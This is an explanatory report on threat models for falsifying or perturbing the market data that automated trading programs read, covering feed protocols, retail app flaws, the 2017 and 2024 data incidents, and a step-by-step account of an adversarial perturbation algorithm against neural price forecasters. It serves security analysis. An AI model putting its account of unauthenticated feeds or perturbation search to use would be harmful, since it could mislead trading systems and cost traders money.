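# Threat models for real-time manipulation of the data that automated trading systems read

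## How market data reaches an automated trader, and what a threat model states

In automated trading, also called algorithmic trading, computer programs decide when to buy and sell financial assets and send the orders. The programs use live data, including prices, other traders' orders and sometimes news. In high-frequency trading, the fastest kind, a program makes too many trades too quickly for a person to check each one. Anyone who can change the incoming data while the market is open may therefore be able to change what the programs buy and sell. Human traders have long tried this with misleading orders. In the early 2020s, computer scientists began publishing experiments on a newer version, in which the attacker uses a computer to work out which change to the data will fool a machine-learning model.

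How exposed a program is depends a good deal on the route its data takes. That route starts in the exchange's order book.

### The order book

An order book is the list of unfilled buy and sell orders for an asset, arranged by price, with the number of shares at each price. Most entries are limit orders, which fix the worst price the trader will accept. A market order names only a quantity and takes the best price available. Here is a small invented book:

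| Buyers' price | Shares wanted | Sellers' price | Shares for sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10.00 | 300 | $10.02 | 200 |
| $9.99 | 500 | $10.03 | 400 |
| $9.98 | 800 | $10.04 | 600 |

The best bid is $10.00 and the best offer is $10.02, so the spread, or the gap between them, is 2 cents. Depth is the number of shares waiting, which is 300 at the best bid and 1,600 across all three buying prices.

Now suppose a market order to buy 500 shares arrives. The matching engine, the exchange's program for pairing buyers with sellers, fills 200 shares at $10.02 and 300 at $10.03. That leaves 100 shares at $10.03, which is now the best offer, and widens the spread to 3 cents. *Market Manipulation as a Security Problem* (Mavroudis, 2019) explains that when several orders wait at the same price, most share exchanges fill the oldest first.

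### From the matching engine to a new order

Deutsche Börse's *Insights into Trading System Dynamics* (2025) gives timings for its Eurex derivatives exchange and Xetra share market. When an order changes the book, for example by setting a new best bid, the matching engine updates the book and sends the change to the public data feed before it replies to the trader who placed the order. For futures, the public message leaves first in more than 99.4 percent of cases, by a median of 1.5 microseconds (millionths of a second) for a change to the book and 7.5 microseconds for a trade.

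A direct feed carries that message from the exchange to the subscriber. Firms that rent space in the exchange's data centre (co-location) receive it about 2 microseconds later. The exchange equalises their cable lengths to within 35 centimetres so that no firm gains an advantage by being closer.

American shares trade on many exchanges at once, so the country also has a consolidated feed. *Testing replication for an agent-based model of market fragmentation and latency arbitrage* (2026) describes how a central processor takes the best bid and best offer from each exchange and publishes the highest bid and the lowest offer, together called the National Best Bid and Offer, with the names of the exchanges that hold them. NYSE and Nasdaq each administer part of this system today. DataCT expects to take over as the single administrator on 1 April 2027, but according to its *New Agreements Required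 for Tape A, B and C Market Data* (2026), the feeds and processors will stay as they are. The European Union is only now getting an equivalent. A-Team Insight, a trade publication, reported that the EU's securities regulator had authorised EuroCTP to run one for shares and exchange-traded funds, with a start planned for 14 September 2026.

The consolidated feed is slower than a direct one, though by much less than it used to be. Borrill (2026), in *Engineered Simultaneity*, cites a delay of about 1,128 microseconds in a sample from 2015 and 2016, against tens of microseconds for direct feeds. By July 2026, the processor for shares not listed on Nasdaq took a median of 18.0 microseconds to turn an incoming quote into an outgoing one, according to CTA Plan's *Key Operating Metrics of Tape A&B U.S. Equities Securities Information Processor* (2026). That figure excludes the time a quote takes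 to reach the processor. Tivnan, Dewhurst and colleagues (2019), in *Fragmentation and inefficiencies in US equity markets*, estimated travel time at 128 to 272 microseconds one way by optical fibre between the three main data centres in New Jersey, so distance now adds far more delay than computing. Besides speed, trading firms had to buy direct feeds to get information essential to their operations, as *Roadwork Ahead*, a December 2020 statement by a commissioner of the SEC, the US securities regulator, noted.

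Market data feeds often disagree even when nobody has tampered with them, so a brief mismatch between two feeds is very weak evidence of tampering. Tivnan and colleagues compared the consolidated feed with the combined direct feeds for 30 large American companies through 2016, recording both at one point in New Jersey. They counted more than 120 million episodes in which the two showed different prices, and about 22 percent of all trades took place during one. Borrill argues that the national best price has no single correct value at a given instant, because it depends on where the observer is when the quotes arrive.

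Many traders receive neither feed directly. They rely on a data vendor or a broker, who may leave out some updates before passing the data on. Interactive Brokers' *Watchlist Data Limitations* warns customers that its real-time data does not include every price movement. The broker instead sends snapshots every 250 milliseconds for shares, every 100 for American options and every 5 for currencies. The interval for shares is roughly a thousand times longer than the fibre journeys in New Jersey.

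At the trader's end, software called a feed handler decodes the messages and rebuilds the order book from them. The trading firm writes the feed handler or buys it from a supplier. Software bugs, mistyped orders and other faults often cause errors in market data even without an attacker, so some systems filter out abnormal jumps at this point.

The trading system then computes features, the numbers that the prediction model takes as input. Two research systems that later sections return to use very different features. In *Taking Over the Stock Market* (Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues, 2021), the trading program receives one-minute price records from a broker. It condenses 25 minutes of them into 17 numbers, including recent returns, the variability of the price and its trend, and the model forecasts whether the price will be higher or lower five minutes later. *Adversarial Attacks on Machine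 Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading* (Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2021) uses snapshots of the order book taken a hundredth of a second apart. It reduces each snapshot to the size-weighted average, which is the sum of each price times the number of shares waiting at that price, divided by the total number of shares in the book. A minute of trading gives 6,000 of these averages, from which the model forecasts the price ten seconds ahead.

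The invented book above has a size-weighted average of $10.0068. If someone adds an order to buy 1,200 shares at $9.98, the average drops to $9.9988, although nobody has traded and the best bid and offer have not moved. The average drops even though the order adds demand, because the formula weights each price by the number of shares waiting there. A feature can thus respond to orders that never result in a sale.

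The prediction model turns the features into a forecast. The execution logic then applies rules covering transaction costs, risk limits, the firm's place in the queue and legal constraints, and either places an order or does not. An attack that distorts the forecast does not guarantee a bad trade, since these rules may block it.

Public timings for the forecasting step are vague. Nehemya and colleagues say only that machine-learning models can make multiple predictions "in milliseconds". The whole reaction can be much faster. Deutsche Börse says the shortest possible gap between an outgoing data message and a trader's reply is 2.787 microseconds, a limit set by its own equipment, and in the busiest products around ten firms come within about 0.04 microseconds of it. Some start sending an order before the data message has fully arrived, and divert it to a discard address if the rest of the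 message does not interest them. A model that takes a millisecond is more than 300 times too slow to compete at that speed, so the neural networks in the research literature probably represent a slower tier of trading. An order then takes a median of about 12 microseconds to get from the exchange's network card to the matching engine, where it changes the book and triggers the next update.

### Adversarial examples

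An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered slightly, and on purpose, so that a model gives the wrong output. Nehemya and colleagues write the attacker's aim as

f(x + v) = y

where f is the prediction model, x is the true input (a run of recent prices), v is the perturbation, meaning the deliberate change, and y is the forecast the attacker wants. The attacker also keeps v below a size limit, so that it passes for ordinary price movement.

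A small v can be enough to change a forecast. For example, a simple model might forecast a rise whenever the average price over the last five minutes is above the average for the five minutes before, and a fall otherwise. If the recent average is $10.000 and the earlier one is $10.001, the model forecasts a fall. Adding $0.002 to each recent price changes the forecast to a rise. A neural network has a much more complicated boundary between its two forecasts, and the attacker uses a computer to search for a small change that crosses it.

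The difficulty of the search depends on what the attacker knows. An attacker with white-box knowledge has the complete model, including the numerical weights set in training, and can calculate directly which change will push the output furthest. An attacker with black-box knowledge knows nothing about the model's inner workings. Grey-box knowledge is anything in between, such as knowing which features a firm uses and what type of model it runs, but not the weights.

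An attack computed on one model often transfers to another, even one trained on different data. An attacker who knows little about the victim's model can therefore build a substitute, find a perturbation that fools it, and try the same perturbation on the victim.

In live markets, prices move while the attacker is still computing, so a perturbation fitted to one moment's data may be useless a moment later. An attacker can avoid this problem with a universal perturbation, a single v computed in advance from old data that works on many different inputs x, including ones that arrive after v is computed.

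### The six parts of a threat model

Whether any of this endangers a particular trader depends on the attacker. A threat model describes the attacker's goal, access, knowledge, abilities, costs and need for concealment. The threat models for the two research systems above describe quite different attackers.

| | Nehemya and colleagues | Goldblum and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Profit by sabotaging one or more trading programs | Make other traders' price forecasts wrong |
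| Access | The data stream between broker and program, or the broker itself | An ordinary trader's ability to place orders |
| Knowledge | The full model at first, later none of it | Limited, so the attack has to transfer between types of model |
| Abilities | Change values in the stream as they pass | Add whole numbers of shares at the ten best buying and selling prices |
| Cost | No price put on gaining access | Losses on the attacker's own holdings, and the capital to back every order |
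| Concealment | Changes small enough to escape anomaly filters and regulators | Orders small beside those already in the book |

The assumptions in a threat model trade off against each other. An attacker who changes prices inside the data stream needs access that very few people have but risks no money in the market, while one who places orders needs no break-in but risks having them filled. A high success rate under one set of assumptions is weak evidence that the attack would work for someone who lacks one of the assumed capabilities, so experimental results mean little without the threat model.

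Speed is one of the attacker's abilities, and how much the attacker needs depends largely on the victim. Mavroudis describes the most capable market participants as having heavy computing power, connections to the exchange that take less than a millisecond, and close knowledge of its internal rules. An attacker may need all of these against a program that reads snapshots every hundredth of a second, but has far more time against one that reads a single price record each minute.

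### Three ways a stream can mislead

An attacker can alter the true price after the exchange publishes it. Who sees the false price depends on where this happens. An intruder on one program's connection affects only that program. A dishonest broker, or an intruder who controls a broker's systems, deceives every client who takes the broker's data. Corrupting the consolidated feed would affect all its subscribers, but firms with direct feeds would still receive the true quotes. In each case a correct version exists somewhere, so the victim can in principle detect the false price by comparing sources, provided the comparison allows for the small differences between unaltered feeds.

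Comparing sources does not help against genuine orders placed to deceive, because the exchange reports those accurately. In spoofing, for example, a trader places orders meaning to cancel them before anybody can fill them. Goldblum and colleagues point out that honest and malicious traders receive identical data from an exchange, so in principle every trader sees the deceptive orders and the attacker cannot single out one victim. In practice, less detailed feeds give some accidental protection because they omit some of these orders. A feed that carries only the best quotes leaves out an order placed below the best bid, which a full direct feed would show, and an order that lasts 50 milliseconds can come and go between two of a broker's snapshots.

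Someone who spreads false news does not tamper with the market data itself. Nehemya and colleagues mention hackers who profited by spreading fake news to push a company's share price down. A false public post can reach every trader who follows the source, while a document planted where only one program looks will mislead only that program. Most prediction models do not read news. According to earlier work that Nehemya and colleagues cite, more than 80 percent use technical indicators, which are computed from past prices and trading volumes. Those models can still lose money because of a false story. If other traders believe it and sell, the price falls, and a program that reads only prices will react to the fall even though its feed is accurate.

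## Falsifying the data feed between the exchange and the trader

To change a price after the exchange publishes it, an attacker must control some point on the route to the trader. Nehemya and colleagues consider three such attackers: a hacker who intercepts the data between the broker and one trading program (a "man in the middle"), a dishonest broker, and a hacker who has taken over an honest broker's systems. Malware on the trader's computer or an employee of the exchange could also falsify the data.

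### The possible attackers

An attacker on the network path needs control of equipment that carries the victim's data. For someone trading from a café, that could be the café's wireless router. A firm inside the exchange's data centre receives its feed over a short private cable, so the attacker would have to get into the building or into the network equipment at either end. In both cases, the false data normally reaches only one trader or firm. The sender still has a correct record of what it sent, so the victim can prove the tampering later by comparing that record with the raw data it received. A firm that stored only features computed from the data would have much less evidence.

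Malware changes the data after it arrives, so network protections don't stop it. It affects one machine at a time unless the attacker spreads it widely. It can get in through add-ons: several retail trading platforms let customers install trading robots and chart indicators written by strangers, and some of these can run code outside the platform. For *Are You Trading Stocks Securely?* (2018), a study of retail trading software by the security firm IOActive, a researcher wrote a MetaTrader chart indicator that secretly gave an outsider remote access to the user's computer. MetaTrader warns customers to run add-ons only from sources they trust, but the researcher found online tutorials that show beginners how to turn on the setting that lets add-ons run outside code.

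An attacker whose malware fully controls a machine can erase its logs, but not the broker's records. The attacker could also trade or withdraw money directly through the victim's account, so falsifying prices makes sense mainly for someone who wants the trading program to keep making bad trades unnoticed.

A dishonest broker already has the access it needs to falsify the feed, for every client or only one. Nehemya and colleagues include this attacker because they think market fraud is profitable enough that traders can't assume a broker is honest. In their set-up the broker also carries out the client's orders, which could expose the fraud. A program that buys because of a false price will get its shares at the real price, and over many trades the client may notice the difference. The broker could also falsify the trade confirmations, but the client could still check them against the public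 record of trades. The broker's own logs would be poor evidence, since the broker controls them.

A hacker has to break into an honest broker's or data vendor's systems to falsify its feed, but can then reach everyone who receives that feed. Hacking a vendor can affect more traders, because other companies republish its data. However, vendors often don't execute trades, so the victims get their trade confirmations from a different firm, which the hacker doesn't control, and those confirmations can expose the change. The vendor's copy of the incoming exchange data would also expose it, unless the hacker had altered that copy too.

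An insider at an exchange would need permission to change the software that publishes the feed, and every subscriber would receive the false data. This attacker would reach the most subscribers but would probably also be noticed soonest. Traders also get private replies from the exchange about their own orders, so a false report of an order or a trade would contradict records held outside the exchange.

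### Altering, delaying, dropping and replaying messages

Suppose the best offer for a share is $10.02. An attacker who can alter messages might change this to $10.05. One who can only delay them might hold everything back for two seconds, so that the values the victim's program receives are genuine but out of date. If the price jumps to $10.10 during that time, the program may go on offering shares at $10.04, and the attacker can buy them.

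An attacker can also mislead the trader by dropping messages, without changing any values. If a seller cancels an offer at $10.02 and the cancellation never arrives, the trader's copy of the order book will still show those shares for sale. In a replay, the attacker resends an old message so that an old price looks current.

Three common protections address different parts of this threat. Sequence numbers count the messages in the order the sender issues them, so the receiver notices when one is missing or arrives twice. Encryption scrambles the message so that only someone with the key can read it. Message authentication adds a short code that the sender computes from the message and a secret key. If anyone changes the message on the way, the code no longer matches.

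| Attacker's action | Sequence numbers alone | Encryption alone | Authentication that covers the sequence numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altering | No protection | Hides the content, but may not reveal a change | Reveals the change |
| Delaying | No protection | No protection | No protection |
| Dropping | Reveal the gap | No protection | Reveals the gap |
| Replaying | Reveal a repeated number, unless the attacker changes it | No protection | Reveals the repeat |

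Secure websites use a protocol called TLS, which combines all three and has the server prove its identity with a certificate. Someone who controls the network can still cut a TLS connection or slow it down.

To detect a delay, the receiver needs an accurate clock of its own and the time at which each message left the exchange. A delay is easier to notice on a faster feed. A broker's customer who gets a snapshot every 250 milliseconds would struggle to notice an extra 100 milliseconds, but a firm in the exchange's data centre normally receives data in about 2 microseconds, so the same delay would be 50,000 times its usual latency.

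None of these protections helps against a dishonest or compromised broker. The broker holds the keys, so its false prices pass every check. An exchange could in theory sign each message so that customers could verify it themselves, but a broker that sends snapshots or one-minute price records creates new messages, which the exchange's signature wouldn't cover.

### Protections on direct feeds

Exchanges commonly send direct feeds by multicast, in which the sender transmits each packet once and the network copies it to all subscribers. In MoldUDP64, a widely used format, each packet starts with a session identifier, a sequence number and a count of the messages inside, according to the engineering blog essenceia. A receiver that misses a packet has to detect the gap and request another copy, which Nasdaq supplies from a separate server. FINRA, the private body that regulates American brokers,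 specifies the same procedure for its feeds (*Mold UDP 64 Protocol Specification*, 2024), as does the Japanese trading venue Japannext (*JNX MoldUDP64 Specification*).

In a busy market, the next packet reveals a gap almost at once. In quiet periods, the sender transmits a "heartbeat", a packet that carries the next expected sequence number but no market data. Under Nasdaq's *Moss UDP Protocol Specification*, which covers a similar format, the sender typically does this once a second, so a program could go about a second without knowing it had missed the latest price change.

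The American exchange MEMX has its own format, whose standard header contains a message type, a header length, a session identifier and a sequence number. Neither this header nor the MoldUDP64 one includes an authentication code. A receiver can use their fields to detect accidental losses, but not to check who sent a packet.

Nasdaq also offers a format called SoupBinTCP, in which the customer opens a connection and logs in before any data arrives. The login identifies the customer to the exchange, but a customer worried about false prices needs proof that the data comes from the exchange.

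Speed is a likely reason for leaving authentication out, since checking each incoming message takes time that the fastest firms can't spare. Multicast also makes authentication harder because all subscribers receive the same packet. With an ordinary authentication code, they would all need the same secret key, and any of them could then forge a message. A digital signature avoids this because only the exchange can create it, but it takes more computing.

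Direct feeds in these formats thus seem to depend mostly on keeping outsiders off the network. Exchanges and their customers can also encrypt the link that carries the packets, separately from the feed format. With or without this encryption, an attacker would find it hard to get onto the right piece of equipment, but would probably face few further checks once there.

### Retail trading software

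Retail traders usually receive data over the public internet, where outsiders have more chances to interfere. Between mid-2017 and July 2018, IOActive examined 16 desktop applications, 34 mobile apps and 30 websites from about 40 companies, including Charles Schwab, Fidelity, Interactive Brokers and Robinhood. It found unencrypted data in 9 of the desktop applications and 2 of the mobile apps. IOActive warned that someone with access to part of the network could alter a bid or ask price, causing a user to trade on misleading information.

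The study reports the 9 desktop applications as 64 percent, which is correct out of 14 applications but not out of 16. The longer white paper, IOActive (2018), states that the researcher couldn't run every test on every platform, which probably explains the difference.

These counts don't show how many applications had prices that an attacker could change, because the unencrypted material included passwords, account balances and portfolios as well as trading data. IQ Option, for example, sent everything over an encrypted connection but also sent some requests again unencrypted. These duplicates exposed a code identifying the user's session, a serious flaw, but changing them wouldn't necessarily change the price on the screen.

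Eleven of the mobile apps, or 32 percent, didn't check the server's certificate. Without that check, an app can set up an encrypted connection to an impostor, who can then read and change everything that passes through, including prices. IOActive noted that some attacks of this kind also require tricking the user into installing a false certificate on the phone.

The case closest to automated trading was eSignal, a company that supplies market data to many other trading platforms. Its Data Manager program logged users in over an unencrypted protocol that apparently dated from 1999. The program also had a flaw that let an outsider exhaust its memory and make it unusable. An attacker could have used this flaw to cut off a trader's data without reading or changing any of it.

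By late July 2018, IOActive had reported problems to 19 brokers or at least tried to contact them. Many of the flaws may be gone by now, so the study is weak evidence about current versions. It also covered only the software that customers use and the servers that software connects to directly. The researcher mostly used demonstration accounts, left out the systems inside exchanges and financial institutions, and stated that the work was not about high-frequency trading. The study therefore doesn't show how easily someone could falsify a professional feed.

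### Test prices on real screens, July 2017

An accident in 2017 gives some idea of how far false data can spread. On 3 July, US stock markets closed three hours early for Independence Day. Trading screens around the world then showed absurd prices for companies listed on Nasdaq. DW's *Nasdaq glitch sees one stock rise 3,000%* (2017) reported that Amazon appeared to have fallen 87 percent, Microsoft to have risen 79 percent, and the games company Zynga to have risen more than 3,000 percent. WatersTechnology's *Data Error Hits Nasdaq Tech Stocks on Key Finance Websites* counted 24 affected securities. Apple, Google, Amazon and Microsoft all showed the same price, $123.47.

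The prices were test data. Nasdaq said the consolidated feed for its listed shares had carried the data as part of a normal routine, and outside companies had wrongly published it as real. A spokesman told Bloomberg that the tests took place daily (*Nasdaq Stocks Show Wild Swings; Exchange Cites Third Parties*). Bloomberg's own data service displayed the false prices, as did Google, which said they came from a data partner that had received them from Nasdaq.

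Authentication wouldn't have prevented this, because the messages came from the official source. The receiver's software had to recognise them as tests. According to Nasdaq, only some providers failed to do this, so the same data could be harmless at one company and appear as a market crash at another. Each provider's mistake spread to everyone who relied on that provider.

Nasdaq said that nobody traded at the false prices. Since the American market had closed, the incident provides little evidence of how trading programs would have reacted during trading hours.

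### False price limits, June 2024

A fault on 3 June 2024 affected trading while the market was open. It began in the consolidated feed for shares listed on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), with the price bands that limit how far a share can move in a short time. According to the SEC, the central processor averages the price of a share's trades over the previous five minutes, then sets limits the same fixed percentage above and below that average.

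Berkshire Hathaway's Class A shares were trading at about $622,000 each. Correct price bands would have extended 10 percent in either direction, from roughly $560,000 to $684,000. At about 9:50 a.m., the price dropped to around $185 within seconds.

The Consolidated Tape Association (CTA), which oversees the feed, reported a problem with price bands between 9:30 and 10:27. The CTA said the problem "may have been related to a new software release" (The Stack, 2024). It switched to a second data centre that still ran the old version. NYSE said the fault triggered trading halts in up to 40 securities.

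Wrong limits don't by themselves explain a trade at $185, because a sale at that price should have been impossible until sellers had filled all the better-priced buy orders. Joe Saluzzi, a co-founder of the brokerage Themis Trading, made this objection on the day, in a post that Markets Media's *NYSE Equities* (2024) reproduced. Global Trading's *Falling like dominoes* (2024) reports his later explanation. As he understood it, the false bands were so far from the real price that brokers cancelled their customers' orders as soon as the bands arrived, which emptied the order book, and trades then took place at the false limits.

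If Saluzzi is right, one false number in a feed led automated systems to withdraw real orders, which made the real price collapse. His account fits the facts, but it is one trader's understanding, not an official finding. If it is correct, a direct feed would not have protected traders from the second stage, because by then the trades at $185 were real and every accurate feed would have reported them.

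In a letter to the SEC, *Rulemaking Suggestions in Light of the Events of June 3, 2024*, Interactive Brokers' chief executive, Galik (2024), described further trouble when trading resumed. During the nearly two-hour halt, the feed still showed a last price of about $185. Many retail customers sent market orders, apparently expecting to buy at that price. NYSE reopened the shares at $648,000, and the price climbed to $741,971 within 98 seconds. It then fell by more than $100,000 in a few seconds and ended the day at $631,110.

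The price bands didn't stop the climb. Ten percent above the reopening price is $712,800, so the upper limit must have risen with the price. Galik blames the formula, which averages very few trades just after a reopening and so follows the latest ones closely. Any trading program that estimates the normal price from a few minutes of recent trades has the same weakness.

NYSE cancelled the Berkshire trades at or below $603,718.30, according to Fortune (2024). The exchanges refused to cancel those at very high prices because they were inside the published bands. Interactive Brokers took over many of its customers' trades and put its losses at about $48 million (Interactive Brokers, 2024). Galik had an interest in blaming the exchange, which had turned down his company's claim for compensation, but the loss gives some idea of what a single stale price can cost. Much of it came from people who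 saw $185 on a screen and acted on it, so it doesn't measure how trading programs behave.

The same morning, some of the quotes that IEX, another American exchange, was sending to the consolidated feed stopped updating. IEX found that a hidden software defect had frozen these quotes, which were for securities whose symbols began with the letters A to D. Global Trading reported that the problem also spread to private trading venues, many of which use the consolidated feed to set their own prices.

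Missing data can stop trading. According to Cboe's *Limit Up/Down FAQ*, three of the company's four American share exchanges won't execute orders in a share listed on the fourth until they receive its price bands from the central processor. Bloomberg reported that a feed fault led Nasdaq to halt trading in all its listed shares for about three hours in 2013. An attacker who could only block messages might therefore still cause wide disruption, though not necessarily profit from it.

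### Deliberate falsification

The 2017 and 2024 faults were both accidents. In 2021, Nehemya and colleagues wrote that they knew of no attacks on high-frequency trading systems that use technical indicators, the kind of input their own attack targets. In the real crimes they cite, hackers took over customers' accounts to trade through them, published stolen company information, and spread false news.

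This is only modest evidence that nobody has done it. The accidents came to light quickly because the false prices were obviously wrong, and people post about a 99.97 percent drop on social media within minutes. The changes that Nehemya and colleagues tested averaged about 4 cents on shares worth $141. A victim could easily take such a change for a routine error, and might blame the trading model for any loss. The researchers also point out that firms may recognise a change in a program's behaviour only after the trades are done.

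## Perturbations computed in advance for a live price stream

An attacker who can rewrite a price feed still has to choose which false prices to send. Random changes of a few cents achieve very little. Nehemya and colleagues found changes of the same size that made three neural networks forecast a rise about nine times in ten. They computed these changes in advance, from data that was up to six weeks old by the time they used the changes.

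### The timing problem

Most methods for making adversarial examples start from a complete input. With a photograph, the attacker has the whole picture, can compute for an hour and can alter any pixel. Gong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Real-Time Adversarial Attacks*, explain why this fails on streaming data, with trading systems as one of their examples. The attacker sees only the past and can change only the future, while the model's decision depends on both. They write the change at time t as

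r(t) = g(x(1), ..., x(t − d − 1))

where g is the attacker's procedure for choosing the change, the x's are the data points seen so far, and d is the delay from computing and sending. An attacker who acts at the start of the sequence can change all of it but has seen none of it. One who waits until the end has seen everything and can change nothing.

Computing time makes this worse. According to *ROOM* (2022), a paper on attacks under real-time constraints, methods that improve a perturbation over many rounds are too slow for real-time systems.

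The program that Nehemya and colleagues attacked receives one record a minute, so an attacker with a copy of the model probably has time to compute a new perturbation between records. But each forecast uses 25 records, and the program already holds 24 of them when the last one arrives.

The attacker also doesn't know the correct label (the answer the model should give), which here is whether the price will be higher in five minutes. Suppose an attacker wants the model to forecast a rise and sends a change designed to reverse whatever it was about to forecast. If the model was already going to forecast a rise, it will now forecast a fall.

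### One change for many windows

Nehemya and colleagues address both difficulties with a targeted universal perturbation. Like any universal perturbation, it is computed before the data arrives. "Targeted" means that it always pushes towards the same forecast, so the attacker doesn't need to know what the price will do. Goldblum and colleagues had already computed universal patterns made of orders, which need no access to the feed.

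For example, the simple model from the first section forecasts a rise when the average of the last five prices is above the average of the five before. The perturbation v could lower each of the five earlier prices by 1 cent and raise each of the five later ones by 1 cent, which would add 2 cents to the later average minus the earlier one, whatever the prices are. A forecast of a rise would stay the same, and a forecast of a fall would become a rise unless the later average was originally at least 2 cents below the earlier one. The attacker can therefore prepare this perturbation days in advance, but it will fail when the price is dropping quickly.

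### The algorithm

Nobody can find v for a neural network just by looking at it, so the attacker has to search. The search starts from a set X of past price windows in which rises and falls are equally common. This balance matters because v must leave existing forecasts of a rise alone as well as changing the others. For a model f and a wanted forecast y, the targeted fooling rate is

TFR = (number of x in X for which f(x + v) = y) ÷ (number of x in X)

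The attacker sets a minimum fooling rate, δ, and a maximum size, ε. Size here means the Euclidean length of v, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, written ‖v‖. The search then runs as follows:

1. Set v to zero and divide X into batches.
2. Measure the fooling rate on the first batch. If it is at least δ, go on to the next batch.
3. If it is below δ, find the smallest extra change r for which v + r reaches δ on that batch.
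4. Replace v with v + r. If its length is now more than ε, multiply every entry by ε ÷ ‖v + r‖, which brings the length back to ε.
5. After the last batch, measure the fooling rate on the whole of X. Stop if it is at least δ. Otherwise go through the batches again, up to a fixed number of passes.

If the passes run out, the attacker has to accept a lower fooling rate or a larger perturbation. (The paper's prose prints the condition in step 2 the wrong way round, but its algorithm listing has it right.)

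Step 3 uses a version of the basic iterative method, a standard technique that needs white-box knowledge. It calculates whether raising or lowering each input value would make the model more likely to forecast y, moves each value slightly in that direction, and repeats. Ordinary attacks do this for one input, but r has to work on a whole batch, so the search favours changes that help in many windows.

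Step 4, the projection, shrinks v + r to length ε if it is longer. Suppose ε is 5 cents and v + r has two entries, 6 cents and 8 cents. Its length is 10 cents, so the projection halves the entries to 3 and 4 cents. The pattern keeps its shape but may no longer work on the batch that produced it, so the stopping rule checks all of X.

### Data and models

The experiment used one-minute records of S&P 500 companies. Nehemya and colleagues trained the models on data from 11 September 2017 to 1 January 2018, then computed the perturbations from 120 windows in the next three trading days. They tested the perturbations on 200 windows per week for six weeks, from 5 January to 15 February 2018. Half of each week's windows came before a price rise and half before a fall.

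The program divides each window of 25 records into five blocks of five minutes. For each block, it computes a return (the change in average price from the block before), a standard deviation and a trend. These make up 15 of the 17 features, and the other two appear to be the minute and hour on the clock.

Every feature except the clock depends on differences between prices. If an attacker added 4 cents to all 25 records, the standard deviations and trends would stay the same and the returns would hardly change. A useful v therefore has to vary from minute to minute.

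Of the three networks, one was a plain network with five hidden layers, one was convolutional (it detects short local patterns), and one was recurrent (it processes the data in order). Their accuracy on unaltered test data ranged from 65.6 to 68.3 percent.

### What the fooling rates mean

In the first test, on Google, Amazon, BlackRock, IBM and Apple, the average targeted fooling rate was above 92 percent. All the perturbations were designed to produce a forecast of a rise. Random changes of equal size moved the rate by no more than 2 percentage points on average.

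The 92 percent overstates the attack's effect. Half of the test windows came before a rise, so a reasonable model should forecast a rise about half the time without any attack. A second test, on five companies in each of three price ranges, provides a check on this.

| Average share price | Average change | Targeted fooling rate | Forecasts changed by the attack | Forecasts changed by random noise |
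|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,100 | 26.6 cents | 91.35% | 41.41% | 15.64% |
| $545 | 15.2 cents | 89.55% | 39.58% | 15.96% |
| $141 | 3.6 cents | 93.93% | 43.93% | 18.08% |

The last two columns seem to give the share of windows for which the model's forecast changed. Nehemya and colleagues define them as the share that the model got wrong, but that can't be quite right, because the models got about a third of the unaltered windows wrong, and random noise would hardly have halved that error rate.

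On that reading, subtracting the fourth column from the third gives almost exactly 50 percent in every row. This would happen if the models forecast a rise half the time without an attack and the perturbation almost never turned a rise into a fall. In that case, the attack added 40 to 44 points to the rate and reversed between 79 and 88 percent of the forecasts of a fall, which is still a strong result for such small changes.

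The attack removed the models' advantage over chance but did not make them reliably wrong, because a model that nearly always forecasts a rise is still right about half the time on balanced data. An attacker who wanted every forecast to be wrong would need to know the future price.

In the last column, random noise changed about one forecast in six, but in both directions, so the overall rate barely moved. These models were already sensitive to tiny errors in their data, so someone who only wanted to disrupt them might be able to use random noise instead of an algorithm.

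### The fifth week

The fooling rate was highest in the early weeks and then gradually declined, as Nehemya and colleagues had expected for a perturbation computed from ageing data. The exception was the fifth week, 2 to 8 February 2018, when the market fell sharply several times and the fooling rate was at its lowest. The researchers suggest that a perturbation computed from normal data was less effective at producing a forecast of a rise from windows that contained these falls. The simple model above fails for the same reason.

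The method worked least well in the week with the largest price drops, which limits its use to an attacker who wants a program to buy just before prices drop. A perturbation aimed at a forecast of a drop might have done better that week, but the researchers didn't test one.

### How small the changes are

Nehemya and colleagues describe their perturbations as 0.02 percent of the share price. The averages in the table work out slightly higher, at 0.024 to 0.028 percent. Someone watching the price on a screen would probably not notice either amount.

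The changes are much larger relative to the price movements that the model reads than relative to the price itself. Suppose a $141 share typically moves 1 percent in a day. An American trading day has 78 five-minute periods, so if price movements are independent, the share typically moves 1 percent divided by the square root of 78, or about 0.11 percent, in each period. Lowering the average price of one block by 3.6 cents and raising that of the next by the same amount shifts the return between them by about 0.05 percent. That is almost half a typical move, which makes the change in the forecast less surprising.

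Perturbed prices also had to be in whole cents, because American exchanges quoted nearly all shares that way in 2018. An average change of 3.6 cents would probably survive rounding, with some loss of precision. On a $15 share, a 0.025 percent change is less than 0.4 cents, so rounding would erase most of the pattern. Nehemya and colleagues recommend studying shares below $100 because cheaper shares looked like the safer target for an attacker, but rounding limits how low the share price can be.

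The algorithm does not round prices or keep each minute's closing price between that minute's high and low. A feed handler that checks whether the closing price is in this range could reject some of the altered records. An attacker could add both rules to the search, but this would somewhat lower the fooling rate.

### Transfer between the three models

To test an attacker who doesn't have the victim's model, the researchers computed perturbations on each network and tried them on the other two. The fooling rate was 94 to 95 percent for IBM and 93 to 95 percent for Apple, about as high as on the network they were computed on.

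Nehemya and colleagues call this a black-box test, but all three networks used the same 17 features and training data, so the attacker had what this report calls grey-box knowledge. They attribute the high transfer to the shared preprocessing. The result suggests that a perturbation would work on traders who use the same open-source code, even if they changed the network. It is much weaker evidence that one would work on a firm that, for example, uses 40 minutes of data or adds features from the order book.

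### Overlapping windows

A live feed creates a further difficulty, which the experiment avoided by testing separate windows. If a program makes a forecast every minute, each price record appears in 25 consecutive windows, first as the newest record, then as the second newest, and so on. A fixed perturbation has a different entry for each position, so it requires a different change to the same record every minute, but the feed delivers the record only once.

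Su, Bao and Zhang (2026), in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, point out that earlier attacks on forecasting models ignored the conflict between overlapping windows that change the same moment differently. They require every window that includes a given moment to change it in the same way.

In the simple ten-price model, suppose the attacker repeats the pattern of five lowered and five raised prices every ten minutes. When the pattern lines up with the window, it adds 2 cents to the difference between the averages. One minute later, it adds only 1.2 cents. Five minutes after lining up, the raised prices come first in the window, so the pattern subtracts 2 cents and pushes the model towards predicting a fall.

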